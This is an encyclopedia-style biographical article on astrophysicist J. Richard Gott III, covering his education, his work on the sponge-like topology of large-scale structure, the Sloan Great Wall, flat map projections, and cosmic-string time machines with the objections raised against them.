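# J. Richard Gott III: His Career in Astrophysics and His Copernican Argument for Human Survival

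## Who is J. Richard Gott, and what course did his career take?

John Richard Gott III (born 8 February 1947) is an American astrophysicist and an emeritus professor of astrophysical sciences at Princeton University. He predicted that galaxies cluster in a sponge-like pattern, and later surveys of the sky confirmed this. He also found exact solutions to the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory in which mass and energy curve space and time. One of those solutions would allow a traveller to return to the past. He devised a rule for estimating how long something will last from its present age alone, and in 1993 he applied it to the human species.

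### From Louisville to a doctorate

Gott grew up in Louisville, Kentucky, and has followed astronomy since he was eight. He wrote in a later book that the sizes of the planets and the Sun intrigued him most. Louisville had an unusually active club for young astronomers, with its own observatory and a 21-inch reflecting telescope, and Gott served as its editor, vice-president and president. According to the Astronomical League, a federation of American amateur societies, the club produced eight professional astronomers and physicists. Within four years, three of its members took second, third and fourth place in the Westinghouse Science Talent Search, a national competition for high school seniors.

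Gott won the second-place award in 1965 for a project on how many-sided solids can fill space, and he eventually received the first-place scholarship as well. Accounts of his results at the International Science Fair differ. The League credits him with first place overall in both 1964 and 1965. Gott, talking to fellow astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in StarTalk's *A Cosmic Conversation with J. Richard Gott III*, recalled a first place in mathematics and a trip to Japan.

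He graduated from Harvard in 1969, but the accounts also disagree about his subject. Scientific American's *Richard Gott* and Kentucky to the World's *J. Richard Gott*, a profile from his home state, give it as physics. The Astronomical League and Closer To Truth's *J. Richard Gott III*, a biography from a television series on science and philosophy, give a Bachelor of Science in mathematics, and the League adds that he graduated summa cum laude. Mathematics is more likely, because the accounts that give it are more exact and because Gott published a paper on geometry in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1967, while still an undergraduate.

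He then moved to Princeton for a doctorate in astrophysics. Academic Tree's *J. Richard Gott, III* lists his thesis as "Dynamics of Rotating Stellar Systems: Collapse and Violent Relaxation", completed in 1972 under the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer. Violent relaxation is the process by which a collapsing group of stars reaches a steady shape. The group's overall gravitational field changes so fast that it changes each star's energy, and the group becomes steady far sooner than it would through chance encounters between pairs of stars. Princeton's publications print his name as "J. Richard Gott *73", where the asterisk marks a graduate degree and the number its year. He probably finished the thesis in 1972 and formally received the degree in 1973.

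### The Copernican principle in space

As a graduate student, Gott also did an observing project with Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson. The two had discovered the cosmic microwave background, a faint glow left over from the hot early universe, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Gott regards that glow as the best evidence for the Copernican principle, which holds that an observer's location in space or time is unlikely to be special. Much of his own work assumes this principle. Cosmologists mostly apply it to space, and on this view we live near an ordinary star in an ordinary galaxy in an ordinary supercluster.

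In the StarTalk conversation Gott illustrated the principle with three cases from the history of astronomy. The earliest belongs to Christiaan Huygens, the seventeenth-century Dutch polymath, who wanted the distance to Sirius, the brightest star in the night sky. Huygens saw no reason why the Sun should be the brightest thing in the universe, so he supposed that Sirius was another Sun, dimmed only by distance. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, which gives

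distance to Sirius = distance to Sun × √(apparent brightness of Sun ÷ apparent brightness of Sirius).

Gott reckons that Huygens's estimate of the distance to Sirius was right to within a factor of 20, which he calls extraordinary. Part of the error came from assuming that the Sun is a typical star. Sirius gives out roughly 25 times as much light as the Sun, so even a perfect comparison of brightness would have placed it about five times too close.

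Gott's second case is Edwin Hubble's discovery that distant galaxies are all receding from us, the farther ones faster. This seems to put our galaxy at the centre of the universe. Gott remarked that astronomers, after Copernicus, were not going to make that mistake again. They concluded that observers in every galaxy must see the same thing, and simple algebra shows that this is possible. If a galaxy at position *r* recedes from us at speed *Hr*, where *H* is a constant, then observers in another galaxy at position *a*, itself receding at *Ha*, see the first one recede at *H*(*r* − *a*), which is the same law with the same constant. Gott compares the galaxies to pennies stuck to an expanding balloon. From each penny, all the others appear to move away.

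Einstein's equations become tractable for a universe that looks alike from everywhere, and their solutions are the big bang models. George Gamow and his younger colleagues Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman used such models to work out that the early universe must have been hot and that radiation from that time should still fill space. Gott cites their prediction of a temperature of 5 degrees above absolute zero, compared with the measured value of 2.7. He likened this to predicting that a flying saucer 50 feet across would land on the White House lawn and then seeing a 27-foot one arrive. Gott had met people involved in both the prediction and the measurement, including Gamow, who once had him to dinner when he was a student working in Colorado for a summer.

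That success also depended on general relativity, nuclear physics and an estimate of how much matter the universe contains; the principle supplied the uniformity that let Gamow's group combine them. In all three cases, astronomers could later check the conclusion by observation. They have since measured the distance to Sirius by other means, and Penzias and Wilson found the radiation. After a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, Gott applied the same assumption to time, where such checks are harder to make.

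### Caltech, Cambridge and forty years at Princeton

From 1973 to 1974 Gott held a postdoctoral fellowship at the California Institute of Technology, where he attended Richard Feynman's course on quantum electrodynamics but, by his own account, did not do the homework. He spent 1975 as a visiting fellow at Cambridge. He joined the Princeton faculty in 1976 and became a full professor in 1987.

Much of his early research was about the universe as a whole. His paper with the astronomer James Gunn on how matter falls into clusters of galaxies has been cited more than 1,500 times. He also argued for an open universe, one with too little matter for gravity ever to halt the expansion. "Will the Universe Expand Forever?", an article Scientific American lists under his name, made that case from four kinds of evidence: the way distant galaxies recede, the density of matter in space, the age of the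 chemical elements, and the amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

In 1974 Gott proposed a speculative explanation for why the universe contains so little antimatter, although energy turns into matter and antimatter in equal amounts. Physicists can treat an antiparticle as an ordinary particle moving backwards in time. Gott therefore suggested that the big bang sent matter into the future and antimatter into the past, with tachyons, hypothetical particles that always travel faster than light, filling the region between. He now says that the idea "happened to be wrong" and that inflation is a better explanation.

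Inflation is the theory that the very early universe went through a burst of extremely rapid expansion, driven by the energy of the vacuum. Alan Guth, who proposed it, could not explain how the burst ended. The vacuum energy should have turned into particles in separate bubbles, like steam forming in boiling water, and that would have left a universe far lumpier than the one we see. In 1982, Gott proposed that our whole universe lies inside a single bubble. An observer inside it who looks outwards sees back in time, towards the smooth vacuum from which the bubble formed, and does not yet see the other bubbles. By his account, Andrei Linde reached the same idea a few months later, and Andreas Albrecht and Paul Steinhardt did soon after. Their versions, which added the particle physics to the relativity, became known as new inflation, and Gott concedes that they improved on his.

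Gott became emeritus in 2016. Princeton Alumni Weekly listed him among eighteen professors and lecturers moving to emeritus status together and credited him with 40 years of service, which also gives 2016 if counted from 1976. Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Three Wilson School Faculty Transfer to Emeritus Status* (2016) dates the trustees' decision to that June, effective 1 July for all but a few. However, Blanding (2016), in *Faculty Book*, wrote in December 2016 that Gott had "retired last year". Blanding may have meant the previous academic year.

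### Teacher and judge

When Gott arrived at Princeton in 1976, he created one of the first undergraduate courses in general relativity in the United States, and he was still teaching it 25 years later. Dumenigo (2002), in *Gott Time?*, describes him explaining the subject with pizza, string and miniature footballs. His other well-known course, "The Universe", was for non-science students and drew about 240 a semester. From 1999 to 2003 he taught it with Tyson and Michael Strauss, a Princeton colleague who works on galaxies. Tyson taught the first third, Strauss the middle, and Gott the last part, on relativity and cosmology.

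In 1986 Gott succeeded the Nobel laureate Glenn Seaborg as chairman of the judges of the Science Talent Search, the competition that had given him his start, and he held the post for 14 years. He told Scientific American that the best students stayed at "the same high level". He also noticed schools with no history of success producing one semifinalist, then two or three the next year, which usually meant that a gifted teacher had started a research programme there. He inferred that a good deal of talent goes unnoticed in schools without such a teacher.

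He also helped the Astronomical League set up its National Young Astronomer Award in 1991 by advising it on how to combine the judges' rankings. If the organisers simply averaged the ranks, one hostile judge could defeat the candidate the others preferred. For example, a candidate placed first by three judges and tenth by a fourth would average 3.25 and lose to a rival with three second places and one first, who would average 1.75. Gott recommended using Zipf's law, which gives rank *n* a weight of 1/*n*, so that the first candidate would win by 3.1 to 2.5. In 1996, a candidate with three of the four first-place votes would have lost without Gott's advice.

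### Honours

In 1975, the Astronomical Society of the Pacific gave Gott his first major professional honour, the Trumpler Award, for his doctoral thesis. The society reserves the award for recent doctoral research it considers "unusually important to astronomy". From 1977 to 1981 he held a Sloan Fellowship, which supports promising scientists early in their careers.

In 1998, the Astronomical League gave Gott its annual award for his contributions to cosmology, his public observing sessions, his judging and his advice to the Hayden Planetarium in New York on its renovation. Princeton gave him its President's Award for Distinguished Teaching the same year. The university had established that prize in 1991, with gifts from two alumni, to reward excellent teaching of undergraduates and graduate students, according to Princeton University's *Four faculty members recognized for outstanding teaching*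 (2003).

### Books for general readers

*Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* (2001) explains what kinds of travel to the future and the past known physics permits. The review magazine *Booklist* chose it as one of its four science books of the year. Gott wrote *Sizing Up the Universe* with Robert Vanderbei, a Princeton professor of operations research who photographs the sky from his garden. The book compares the sizes and distances of astronomical objects and explains how astronomers measure them. *The Cosmic Web* (2016) is about how galaxies are arranged.

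*Welcome to the Universe*, also from 2016, grew out of the course with Tyson and Strauss and keeps its three-part division, with Gott writing on relativity and cosmology. He also supplied an upper limit on the number of possible chess games for Tyson's opening chapter on very large quantities. A player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and if someone always does so, no game can run beyond about 5,900 moves. Gott then searched for a position with as many options as possible and found one with 133 moves for White and 124 replies for Black, or 16,492 combinations. Raising that number to the power of 5,900 gives roughly 10^25,000. Gott acknowledges that he has not proved that no position offers more combinations.

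Three companion volumes followed. One is a book of problems for readers who want to do the calculations themselves, which Princeton University Press (*Welcome to the Universe*) calls an essential companion to the original. *A Brief Welcome to the Universe* (Tyson, Strauss and Gott, 2021) is a pocket-size version, which Gott ended with a plea for humanity to spread into space. Neil deGrasse Tyson's *Welcome to the Universe in 3D* (2022), written with Gott, Strauss and Vanderbei, contains paired colour images that readers see in three dimensions through a viewer folded into the cover. Gott appears to have published no new book since, including in 2025 and 2026.

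## What did he find out about how galaxies are arranged?

Gravity gathers galaxies into clusters of hundreds or thousands, and the clusters form a larger pattern that astronomers call large-scale structure. Gott first studied how a single cluster grows. In the 1980s he began studying the whole pattern, and later he worked on how to draw it on a flat sheet.

### How clusters grow and strip their galaxies

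In 1972, the year Gott finished his thesis, he and James Gunn published *Infall of Matter into Clusters of Galaxies*. They considered a patch of the early universe slightly denser than its surroundings. The patch expands with everything else, but its extra gravity slows it until it stops, falls back and settles into a cluster. Gravity pulls less strongly on matter farther out, so that matter turns back later and keeps falling in long after the core has formed.

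Gas also falls into clusters. Early X-ray observations had revealed hot gas inside them, and Gunn and Gott suggested that most of it had come from the space between galaxies. They estimated how much gas should have fallen in and compared this with the amount the X-rays indicated, which let them put an upper limit on the density of intergalactic gas.

Astronomers still cite the paper mainly for a short calculation of what this hot gas does to a spiral galaxy moving through it. The galaxy meets a headwind, whose pressure is the density of the hot gas, ρ, times the square of the galaxy's speed, *V*. The gravity of the galaxy's disc holds its own gas in place. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the masses of stars and gas per unit area of the disc, and *G* is the gravitational constant, the wind strips the gas wherever

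ρ*V*² > 2π*G*Σ₁Σ₂.

The disc thins outwards, so the outer gas is stripped first, and the stripping stops at the radius where the disc's gravity balances the pressure on the gas. Gunn and Gott used this to explain S0 galaxies, which have discs of stars but almost no gas. Walter Baade and Lyman Spitzer, Gott's thesis supervisor, had attributed these galaxies to collisions between spirals, but revised distances to the galaxies implied that such collisions were too rare to explain them.

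Simulations in *Ram Pressure Stripping of Spiral Galaxies in Clusters* (1999) confirmed that the balance gives a good approximation of the radius beyond which a galaxy loses its gas, except near the galaxy's centre, where the pull of its bulge also matters. A spiral that crosses the core of a rich cluster such as Coma keeps its gas only within about 13,000 light-years of its centre and loses about 80 per cent of its diffuse gas. Simulated galaxies generally lose their gas more slowly than the balance implies.

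### Meatballs, Swiss cheese and a sponge

In the early 1980s, cosmologists disagreed about how galaxy clusters are arranged. In *Envelope Polyhedra*, Gott (2019) describes two schools. The American school, under Jim Peebles, held that clusters float separately in a low-density background, like meatballs in soup. The Soviet school, under Yakov Zeldovich, held that galaxies lie on a giant honeycomb around isolated voids, like the holes in Swiss cheese.

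Gott thought that both pictures clashed with inflation. In that theory, the first differences in density came from random quantum fluctuations, which were as likely to lower the density at a given place as to raise it. Swapping the dense and empty regions should therefore leave the same kind of pattern. Swapping them turns a meatball universe into Swiss cheese, so neither picture fits the theory, but a sponge does. *Inflationary cosmology and structure formation*, a 1996 review, explains that a sponge's holes are all connected, as are its solid parts, so filling the holes with cement and etching the sponge away would leave a cement sponge.

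Gott knew of such shapes from school. He did two geometry projects in 1965, which later accounts tend to merge. His Westinghouse project, on polyhedra that fill space, was about how atoms pack together in a metal crystal. Scientific American traces the idea of the cosmic sponge to this project, but Gott traces it to the other, which won first place in mathematics at that year's International Science Fair. That project dealt with infinite surfaces built from regular polygons, and it became his 1967 paper.

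The angles around each corner determine how a surface made of polygons bends. Three squares meet at the corner of a cube, making 270 degrees, and the surface closes up like a sphere. Four squares make 360 degrees and lie flat. With five or six, the total exceeds 360 degrees, so the surface is saddle-shaped at every corner and can extend for ever, with infinitely many holes. Gott found seven such surfaces. A referee pointed out that John Petrie and H. S. M. Coxeter had found three of them in 1926, when both were 19, but the other four were new because Gott had allowed the angles between neighbouring faces to vary. Five of the seven divide space into two interlocking parts of the same shape, as inflation seemed to require of the dense and empty regions.

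### Testing the idea on real galaxies

Gott, Adrian Melott and Mark Dickinson tested the idea in 1986 on a survey by the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics (CfA), which had measured galaxies' distances as well as their positions in the sky. They selected a cube about 190 million light-years on a side, containing 153 galaxies above a fixed brightness. To turn these points into a continuous density, they replaced each galaxy with a ball of matter that fades over about 35 million light-years, roughly the average gap between neighbours. They drew the surface where the density equals its median value, with half the volume on each side. The denser half formed one connected piece and so did the less dense half, each winding through the other. Their computer simulations also showed that gravity turns a sponge-like early distribution of matter into a sponge-like arrangement of galaxies.

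They chose a number called the genus as their measure. Gott (1987), in *The Sponge-Like Topology of Large Scale Structure in the Universe*, defines it as the number of doughnut-like holes in a surface minus the number of isolated regions. Fifty separate clusters have a genus of −50, while a sponge has a positive genus because it is in one piece and has many holes.

A computer can calculate the genus without recognising holes. Gott (1988) explains in *Measuring the Topology of Large-Scale Structure in the Universe* that the program stores the density on a grid of small cubes, so the region has a stepped surface made of squares, with all its curvature at the corners. As in the school project, the program adds up how far the angles at each corner fall short of 360 degrees, divides the total by 720 and changes the sign. For example, a single cube has eight corners, each 90 degrees short, so the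 total is 720 degrees and the genus is −1, as it should be for one isolated region.

### The genus curve

The genus depends on the density at which one draws the surface. Let *v* be that threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average. If the fluctuations are random in the Gaussian sense, meaning that waves of every length overlap without any coordination and the densities follow a bell curve, the genus per unit volume is

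*g* = *A*(1 − *v*²) exp(−*v*²/2).

Andrew Hamilton, Gott and David Weinberg derived this formula in 1986, though other mathematicians and cosmologists had also obtained it, some of them years earlier. The height *A* depends on how strong the fluctuations are at different sizes, but the shape of the curve does not, so the shape tests only whether the fluctuations are random.

| *v* | Share of space above the threshold | Calculation | *g* | What the surface encloses |
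|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | *A* × 1 × 1 | *A* | a sponge |
| 1 | 16 per cent | *A* × 0 × 0.61 | 0 | the changeover |
| 2 | 2 per cent | *A* × (−3) × 0.135 | −0.41*A* | isolated clusters |

A positive value means holes outnumber separate pieces, and a negative value means the reverse. Because the formula uses only the square of *v*, the curve is the same on the low-density side, where the separate pieces below *v* = −1 are voids. A random universe therefore contains both meatballs and Swiss-cheese holes at extreme densities, with a sponge in between. The whole curve would shift to the left if clusters were separate even at moderate densities, as in the meatball picture, and to the right if galaxies formed walls around bubbles.

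The pattern today also preserves information about the early universe. While the fluctuations are still small, gravity strengthens all of them in the same proportion, so a place one standard deviation above average remains one standard deviation above average, and the surfaces stay connected in the same way. In Gott's simulations, strong clustering had set in only on scales below about a third of the smoothing length, so the smoothed map still showed the early pattern. In simulations of cold dark matter, slow-moving invisible matter that supplies most of the gravity, the final curve closely matched the one he calculated from the starting conditions, with no adjustable numbers. The observed galaxies also fitted, but he wanted larger samples before drawing firm conclusions.

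Success on this test is evidence for random beginnings, which inflation predicts but another theory might also produce. The test also picks up something that the usual statistics miss. Most studies measure only the power spectrum, which is the strength of the fluctuations at each size, but Bucher (2016), in *Is the universe a sponge?*, points out that a meatball universe and a Swiss-cheese universe can have the same power spectrum.

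### Bubbles, and what larger surveys found

A rival to the sponge picture appeared the same year. Valerie de Lapparent, Margaret Geller and John Huchra mapped 1,100 galaxies in a long, thin strip of sky and saw them lying on the surfaces of bubbles up to 150 million light-years across. Physics Today's *Redshift Surveys of Galaxies Find a Bubbly Universe* (1986) quotes their comparison with "the suds in the kitchen sink". Gott replied that a thin slice of Swiss cheese and a thin slice of sponge can look identical, because the sponge's connections run above and below the slice. Thin slices of simulations with a sponge-like structure in three dimensions also looked bubbly.

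Larger surveys have since supported him. *The topology of the QDOT IRAS redshift survey* found a spongelike arrangement in galaxies selected across the whole sky by their infrared light. Later, *Using the Topology of Large Scale Structure to constrain Dark Energy* (2010) cited results for bright red galaxies in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, smoothed over roughly 100 and 160 million light-years. The height of the curve matched simulations and closely followed the starting conditions. *3D Genus Topology of Luminous Red Galaxies* (2008) calls the agreement in shape "remarkable". The most sensitive tests for random beginnings now use the cosmic microwave background, and Bucher reported in 2016 that they had found no statistically significant departure from randomness.

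On smaller scales the curve becomes lopsided, as expected. *Topology of non-linear structure in the 2dF Galaxy Redshift Survey* (2008) explains that gravity has had time to pull matter into compact clumps on these scales. Gott had already seen this in 1988, when galaxy data smoothed over about 30 million light-years showed a small shift towards meatballs, generally larger than the shift in his cold dark matter simulations. One sample of 877 galaxies showed a large shift because one huge supercluster, Perseus-Pisces, dominated it.

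The method has a weakness, noted in the 1996 review. Heavy smoothing could make almost any universe look random, because it averages over many small regions, and averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve whatever they started as. Gott had partly dealt with this by running his program on artificial bubble universes, where he could still detect the bubbles as long as the smoothing length was less than a quarter of their diameter. His finest smoothing was short enough to reveal bubbles of the size de Lapparent's team described, but the real galaxies shifted in the opposite direction. This is good evidence against bubbles, though it does not exclude subtler departures from randomness.

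### A map of the whole universe

This structure is hard to show on paper because the distances differ so much. On an ordinary map that reaches the edge of the visible universe, the Sloan galaxies shrink to a blob at the centre. In *A Map of the Universe* (2005), Gott, Jurić and colleagues calculated that a scale large enough to show them clearly would need 256 more journal pages. Their map shows a thin slice of space above the Earth's equator, from the planet's core to the big bang, on a strip about 6 inches wide and 48 inches tall. It uses a projection Gott had devised in 1972.

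The horizontal axis gives direction, measured around the celestial equator. The vertical axis gives the natural logarithm of distance from the Earth's centre, ln *r*. For remote galaxies, *r* is their present distance, which includes the expansion of space since their light set out. Because ln(10*r*) = ln *r* + 2.3, every tenfold increase in distance takes up the same height, whether near the Earth or among remote galaxies.

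The map also preserves small shapes. A small square of side *s* at distance *r* spans an angle of *s*/*r* as seen from the Earth, and this is its width on the map. Its far side lies at distance *r* + *s*, so its height on the map is ln(1 + *s*/*r*), which for small *s* is almost exactly *s*/*r*. Width and height shrink by the same factor, so the square remains a square. A large object appears bent because the factor changes between its near and far sides. Objects are also drawn in proportion to their size in the sky, so the Sun and the Moon would be the same size on the map.

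### The Sloan Great Wall

The most prominent feature among the map's 126,594 Sloan galaxies and quasars is a band of galaxies about a billion light-years away. Sloan astronomers had noticed it early in the survey. Gott and colleagues named it the Sloan Great Wall and compared it with the Great Wall that Geller and Huchra had reported in 1989. Measured along their curves, the Sloan wall is now 450 megaparsecs long and the older wall 240 (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). To find how long the walls were when their light left them, the team divided by the expansion of the universe since then, a factor of 1.073 for the Sloan wall and 1.029 for the older one. This gave 1.37 billion light-years for the Sloan wall and 758 million for the older one, so the Sloan wall was 80 per cent longer and the largest structure known at the time.

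The older wall spanned the entire survey in which it was found. *Mapping the Cosmic Web with the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* notes that the Sloan survey, by contrast, was large enough to reveal a bigger structure than the wall found in it. That suggests the universe evens out on the largest scales, as the Copernican principle leads one to expect.

Whether the wall counts as one object depends on the density threshold used to define it. A two-dimensional version of Gott's topology program identified it as a single connected structure at the median density, but in a spongelike arrangement of galaxies, nearly all dense regions are connected at that threshold. Astronomers who set a higher threshold divide the wall into several superclusters, and some regard it as a chance alignment.

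The size of the Sloan Great Wall is consistent with standard cosmology. Gott's team cites a set of 275 simulated surveys, more than 10 per cent of which showed something similar, although these were counted by eye. Astronomers have since reported much larger patterns, including a group of quasars some 4 billion light-years long, a "Giant Arc" of about 3.3 billion, and a clustering of gamma-ray bursts that may span 10 billion. Quipu, a chain of galaxy clusters announced in 2025, is about as long as the Sloan wall. Some of the discoverers argued that the largest patterns contradict the idea that the universe is uniform on average. However, most of those patterns are made of thinly scattered objects, which both people and computers easily join up. In 2025, Till Sawala and colleagues applied the same search methods to a very large simulation of a standard universe and found that patterns like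 the Giant Arc are common in it. The evidence against a uniform universe therefore looks weak.

### A flat map of the Earth

Gott also returned to an older mapping problem, how to flatten a globe with the least error. In 2008 he and the physicist David Goldberg had proposed six measures of error: distortion of local shapes, distortion of areas, bending of straight routes, lopsidedness, wrong distances, and cuts that separate neighbouring places. They scaled each error so that a plain grid of latitude and longitude scores 1, then added the squares. The grid totals 6 and a globe totals 0. The best established map was the Winkel Tripel, used by *National Geographic*, which scored 4.563. Gott's own variant scored only slightly better, at 4.497.

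Gott, Goldberg and Vanderbei (2021), in *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel*, reduced the score to 0.881 by printing the map on both sides of a disc, with the Northern Hemisphere on the front and the Southern on the back. Gott got the idea from polyhedra. An 1886 map by Émile Guyou shows the two hemispheres as adjoining squares. Folded shut and taped at the edges, it becomes an envelope, which is a polyhedron with two faces and no volume. As the faces are given more and more sides, they approach circles. On the disc, a string can pass over the rim from northern to southern South America, so the map has no cuts.

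If the scale makes distances from each pole exact, the worst distortion is at the equator. The equator is a quarter of the way round the globe from the pole, or π/2 Earth radii, so on the disc it becomes a circle of that radius, which is π/2, or 1.57, times its true length. A different scale spreads the error evenly, making distances from the poles 22.2 per cent too short and short distances along the equator 22.2 per cent too long, with no other distance further off. All six errors are smaller on the disc than on the Winkel Tripel, so the disc would score better however one weighted them.

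The obvious drawback is that a reader sees only half the world at a time, which none of the six errors measures. Gott and colleagues reply that the same is true of a globe, and that someone who holds the disc edge-on against the nose can see the north with one eye and the south with the other.

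## How could cosmic strings make a time machine, and does the idea survive its critics?

Gott's work on time travel grew out of an undergraduate thesis. In 1981 he suggested that Mark Alpert, a Princeton senior, work out general relativity for "flatland", an imaginary universe with two dimensions of space instead of three. Alpert recalls in Princeton Alumni Weekly that masses in flatland turned out not to attract one another, although each still changes the shape of the space around it. Gott, Simon and Alpert extended the result to a mass with an electric charge in *General relativity in a (2+1)-dimensional space-time* (1986). In 1998 Gott told Alpert that flatland had "led to my work on cosmic strings".

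### One string and a missing wedge

A cosmic string is a hypothetical thread of energy left over from the early universe, extremely thin and dense. Several theories of particle physics allow such strings, but astronomers have never found one. A long, straight string looks the same all along its length, so a slice across it resembles a two-dimensional universe with a single mass in it. Gott (1985), in *Gravitational Lensing Effects of Vacuum Strings*, showed that the two match exactly. Alexander Vilenkin had already found the approximate shape of space around a lightweight string. Gott's solution also holds for heavy strings and covers the inside of the string, where a cross-section of space is shaped like a spherical cap. The cap joins smoothly onto the cone-shaped space outside.

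One can make this cone from a paper disc by cutting out a wedge and taping the edges together. The paper is still flat everywhere except at the tip, which is why a string does not pull on an object at rest beside it. The missing angle is

*D* = 8π*G*μ/*c*²,

where μ is the string's mass per unit length, *G* the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light.

Because of the missing wedge, two straight routes can lead from one place to another, one on each side of the string. Light from a quasar behind the string would arrive by both routes, so an observer would see two images of equal brightness. Gott suggested looking for such pairs.

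The two routes can differ in length. Suppose that planets A and B are a distance *L* apart, and that the string lies slightly to one side of the line between them. If the cone is laid flat with the missing wedge pointing away from that line, the direct route has length *L*. A ship on the other route flies to one edge of the wedge and continues immediately from the other, because the two edges are the same place. If the string's distance from the line is much smaller than *L*, this route has a length of about *L* cos(*D*/2). With a missing angle of 60 degrees, that is 0.87*L*. A ship flying at 95 per cent of the speed of light would cover it in 91 per cent of the time light takes on the direct route. The ship would therefore arrive before light that took the direct route, although it would never outrun light travelling beside it.

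### Two strings and a loop in time

Physicists knew long before Gott that general relativity permits closed timelike curves, paths that always run towards the local future yet return to the event where they started. Kurt Gödel found the first solution with such curves in 1949, but it described an entire rotating universe unlike ours. In the 1980s Kip Thorne and his colleagues studied wormholes, tunnels between distant regions, which would need matter with negative energy to hold them open. Deser and Jackiw (1992), in *Time Travel?*, point out that anyone can pick a strange geometry and use Einstein's equations to calculate the matter it would require, but that matter is usually unphysical. Cosmic strings are hypothetical, but they have positive energy and their physics is conventional. This made the solution in Gott (1991), *Closed timelike curves produced by pairs of moving cosmic strings*,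 harder to dismiss.

His time machine uses the shortcut twice. On the first leg, the ship leaves A, takes the short way round a string and reaches B before light travelling the direct route. In relativity, when two events are too far apart for light on the direct route to connect them, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which happened first. For one observer, the string is rushing past in the opposite direction to the ship, and the ship arrives at B at the same moment it left A.

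The ship must still get home for this to be time travel. Gott added a second string, parallel to the first and moving the other way. The ship turns round at B and takes the short way back past this string. The same observer again finds departure and arrival simultaneous, so the ship is back at A at the moment it set out. *Cosmic Strings and Chronology Protection* describes the loop in these steps. If the strings move a little faster, the traveller gets home early enough to shake hands with a younger self who is about to leave.

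The speed required follows from the length of the shortcut. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light takes a time of about *L* cos(*D*/2)/*c*. An observer moving at speed *v* finds departure and arrival simultaneous if *v*/*c* equals *c* times this travel time, divided by *L*. Since the ship must be slower than light, each string has to satisfy

*v*/*c* > cos(*D*/2).

Deser and Jackiw attribute the same condition to Gott. For strings with a missing angle of 60 degrees, the threshold is 87 per cent of the speed of light.

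Realistic strings would be far lighter. In 2005, Shlaer and Tye's *Cosmic String Lensing and Closed Time-like Curves* put the observational upper limit on *G*μ/*c*² at about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and later limits are tighter. At a value of 10⁻⁷, a string would still have a mass of more than a thousand trillion tonnes per centimetre. The missing angle would be about half an arcsecond, and cos(*D*/2) would be only 8 × 10⁻¹³ less than 1. The strings would have to move within a quarter of a millimetre per second of the speed of light, with about 800,000 times their energy at rest. Strings a thousand times lighter would have to move a million times closer to the speed of light.

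### What the machine could not do

A traveller could not use the strings to visit a time before the closed timelike curves exist, such as ancient Rome. *Energy-Momentum Restrictions on the Creation of Gott Time Machines* (Carroll, Farhi and colleagues, 1994) describes a complete slice through Gott's spacetime with no such curve in its past. The curves appear only as the strings approach each other. The absence of visitors from the future is therefore no evidence against such machines, because perhaps nobody has built one yet.

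Going back one year would also take a machine with half the mass of our galaxy, Gott told Princeton University in 2001. He said that only "supercivilizations" could attempt it, and that finding out whether such a machine could work might require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not have.

Gott considers travel to the future much easier than travel to the past, because moving clocks run slow. The cosmonaut Sergei Avdeyev spent 748 days in orbit and came home a fiftieth of a second younger than he would have been had he stayed on Earth. A traveller who flew to a star almost 500 light-years away and back at 99.995 per cent of the speed of light would age 10 years while the Earth aged 1,000.

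### Could anyone set the strings moving?

Stanley Deser, Roman Jackiw and Gerard 't Hooft had written in 1984 that moving strings without spin could not produce closed timelike curves, so Gott's result contradicted them directly. They replied in *Physical cosmic strings do not generate closed timelike curves* (1992) that no physical source could have the motion he needed. Their objection concerns the momentum of the two strings together. Momenta in flatland gravity do not simply add up, and the angle missing around the pair follows from

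sin(*D*pair/4) = sin(*D*/2) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Two strings at rest, each with a missing angle of 60 degrees, together remove 120 degrees. When the strings move at 87 per cent of the speed of light, the right-hand side of the equation reaches 1 and the pair removes all 360 degrees. At any higher speed the equation has no solution, because a sine cannot exceed 1. The pair then has the total momentum of a tachyon, or faster-than-light particle, even though each string is slower than light. Gott's time loop becomes possible at exactly the speed where this happens. Deser and Jackiw concluded that only tachyons could produce such a pair.

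Sean Carroll, Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Ken Olum disagree with that reasoning, though they too conclude that nobody could build the machine. They showed that in a closed universe, whose space is finite, ordinary particles at rest could decay into a pair moving fast enough, so the total momentum is not unphysical in itself. They also proved that in an open universe whose total momentum is of the ordinary kind, no group of particles can ever gain enough energy to form Gott's pair. A closed universe can supply the energy, and Carroll, Farhi and Guth at first thought that a time machine would form there, but 't Hooft showed them that the universe would collapse to zero volume first.

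Deser and Jackiw also objected that Gott's spacetime has closed timelike curves infinitely far away at all times, which they regard as unphysical. This argument is weaker because, as the 2002 review *Constructing Time Machines* remarks, it is hard to see why anyone should rule out such curves at infinity without having already decided that time loops are impossible.

Gott's solution remains valid for strings that have always moved at the necessary speed, but the proofs show that nobody could accelerate strings to that speed from an ordinary start. *A Tribute to S. Deser* (2023) still gives the tachyonic momentum and the collapse as the outcome of the debate. However, the proofs treat the strings as particles in two-dimensional space, which works only if the strings are infinitely long, straight and parallel. Real strings could bend and close into loops. Shlaer and Tye found that a long elliptical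 loop whose sides start out moving slowly would collapse into two nearly parallel stretches passing each other at enormous speed. The loop could do this without becoming a black hole, so the necessary energy is attainable in three dimensions.

### Chronology protection

Finite loops of string face a different obstacle. In *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992), Hawking proved that if an infinite universe has no time loops to begin with, none can be created in a finite region of it unless energy density is negative somewhere or a singularity forms. A singularity is a place where the equations of general relativity break down.

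His proof concerns the boundary of the region where time travel would be possible, which is made up of light rays. Traced into the past, these rays wind round for ever inside the finite region, and to stay there they must occupy an ever smaller volume. But matter with positive energy focuses light towards the future, so towards the past the rays can only spread out or keep their spacing, which is a contradiction. The theorem does not apply to Gott's infinite strings, because they do not fit in a finite region, but any machine made from finite lengths of string has to produce a singularity or fail.

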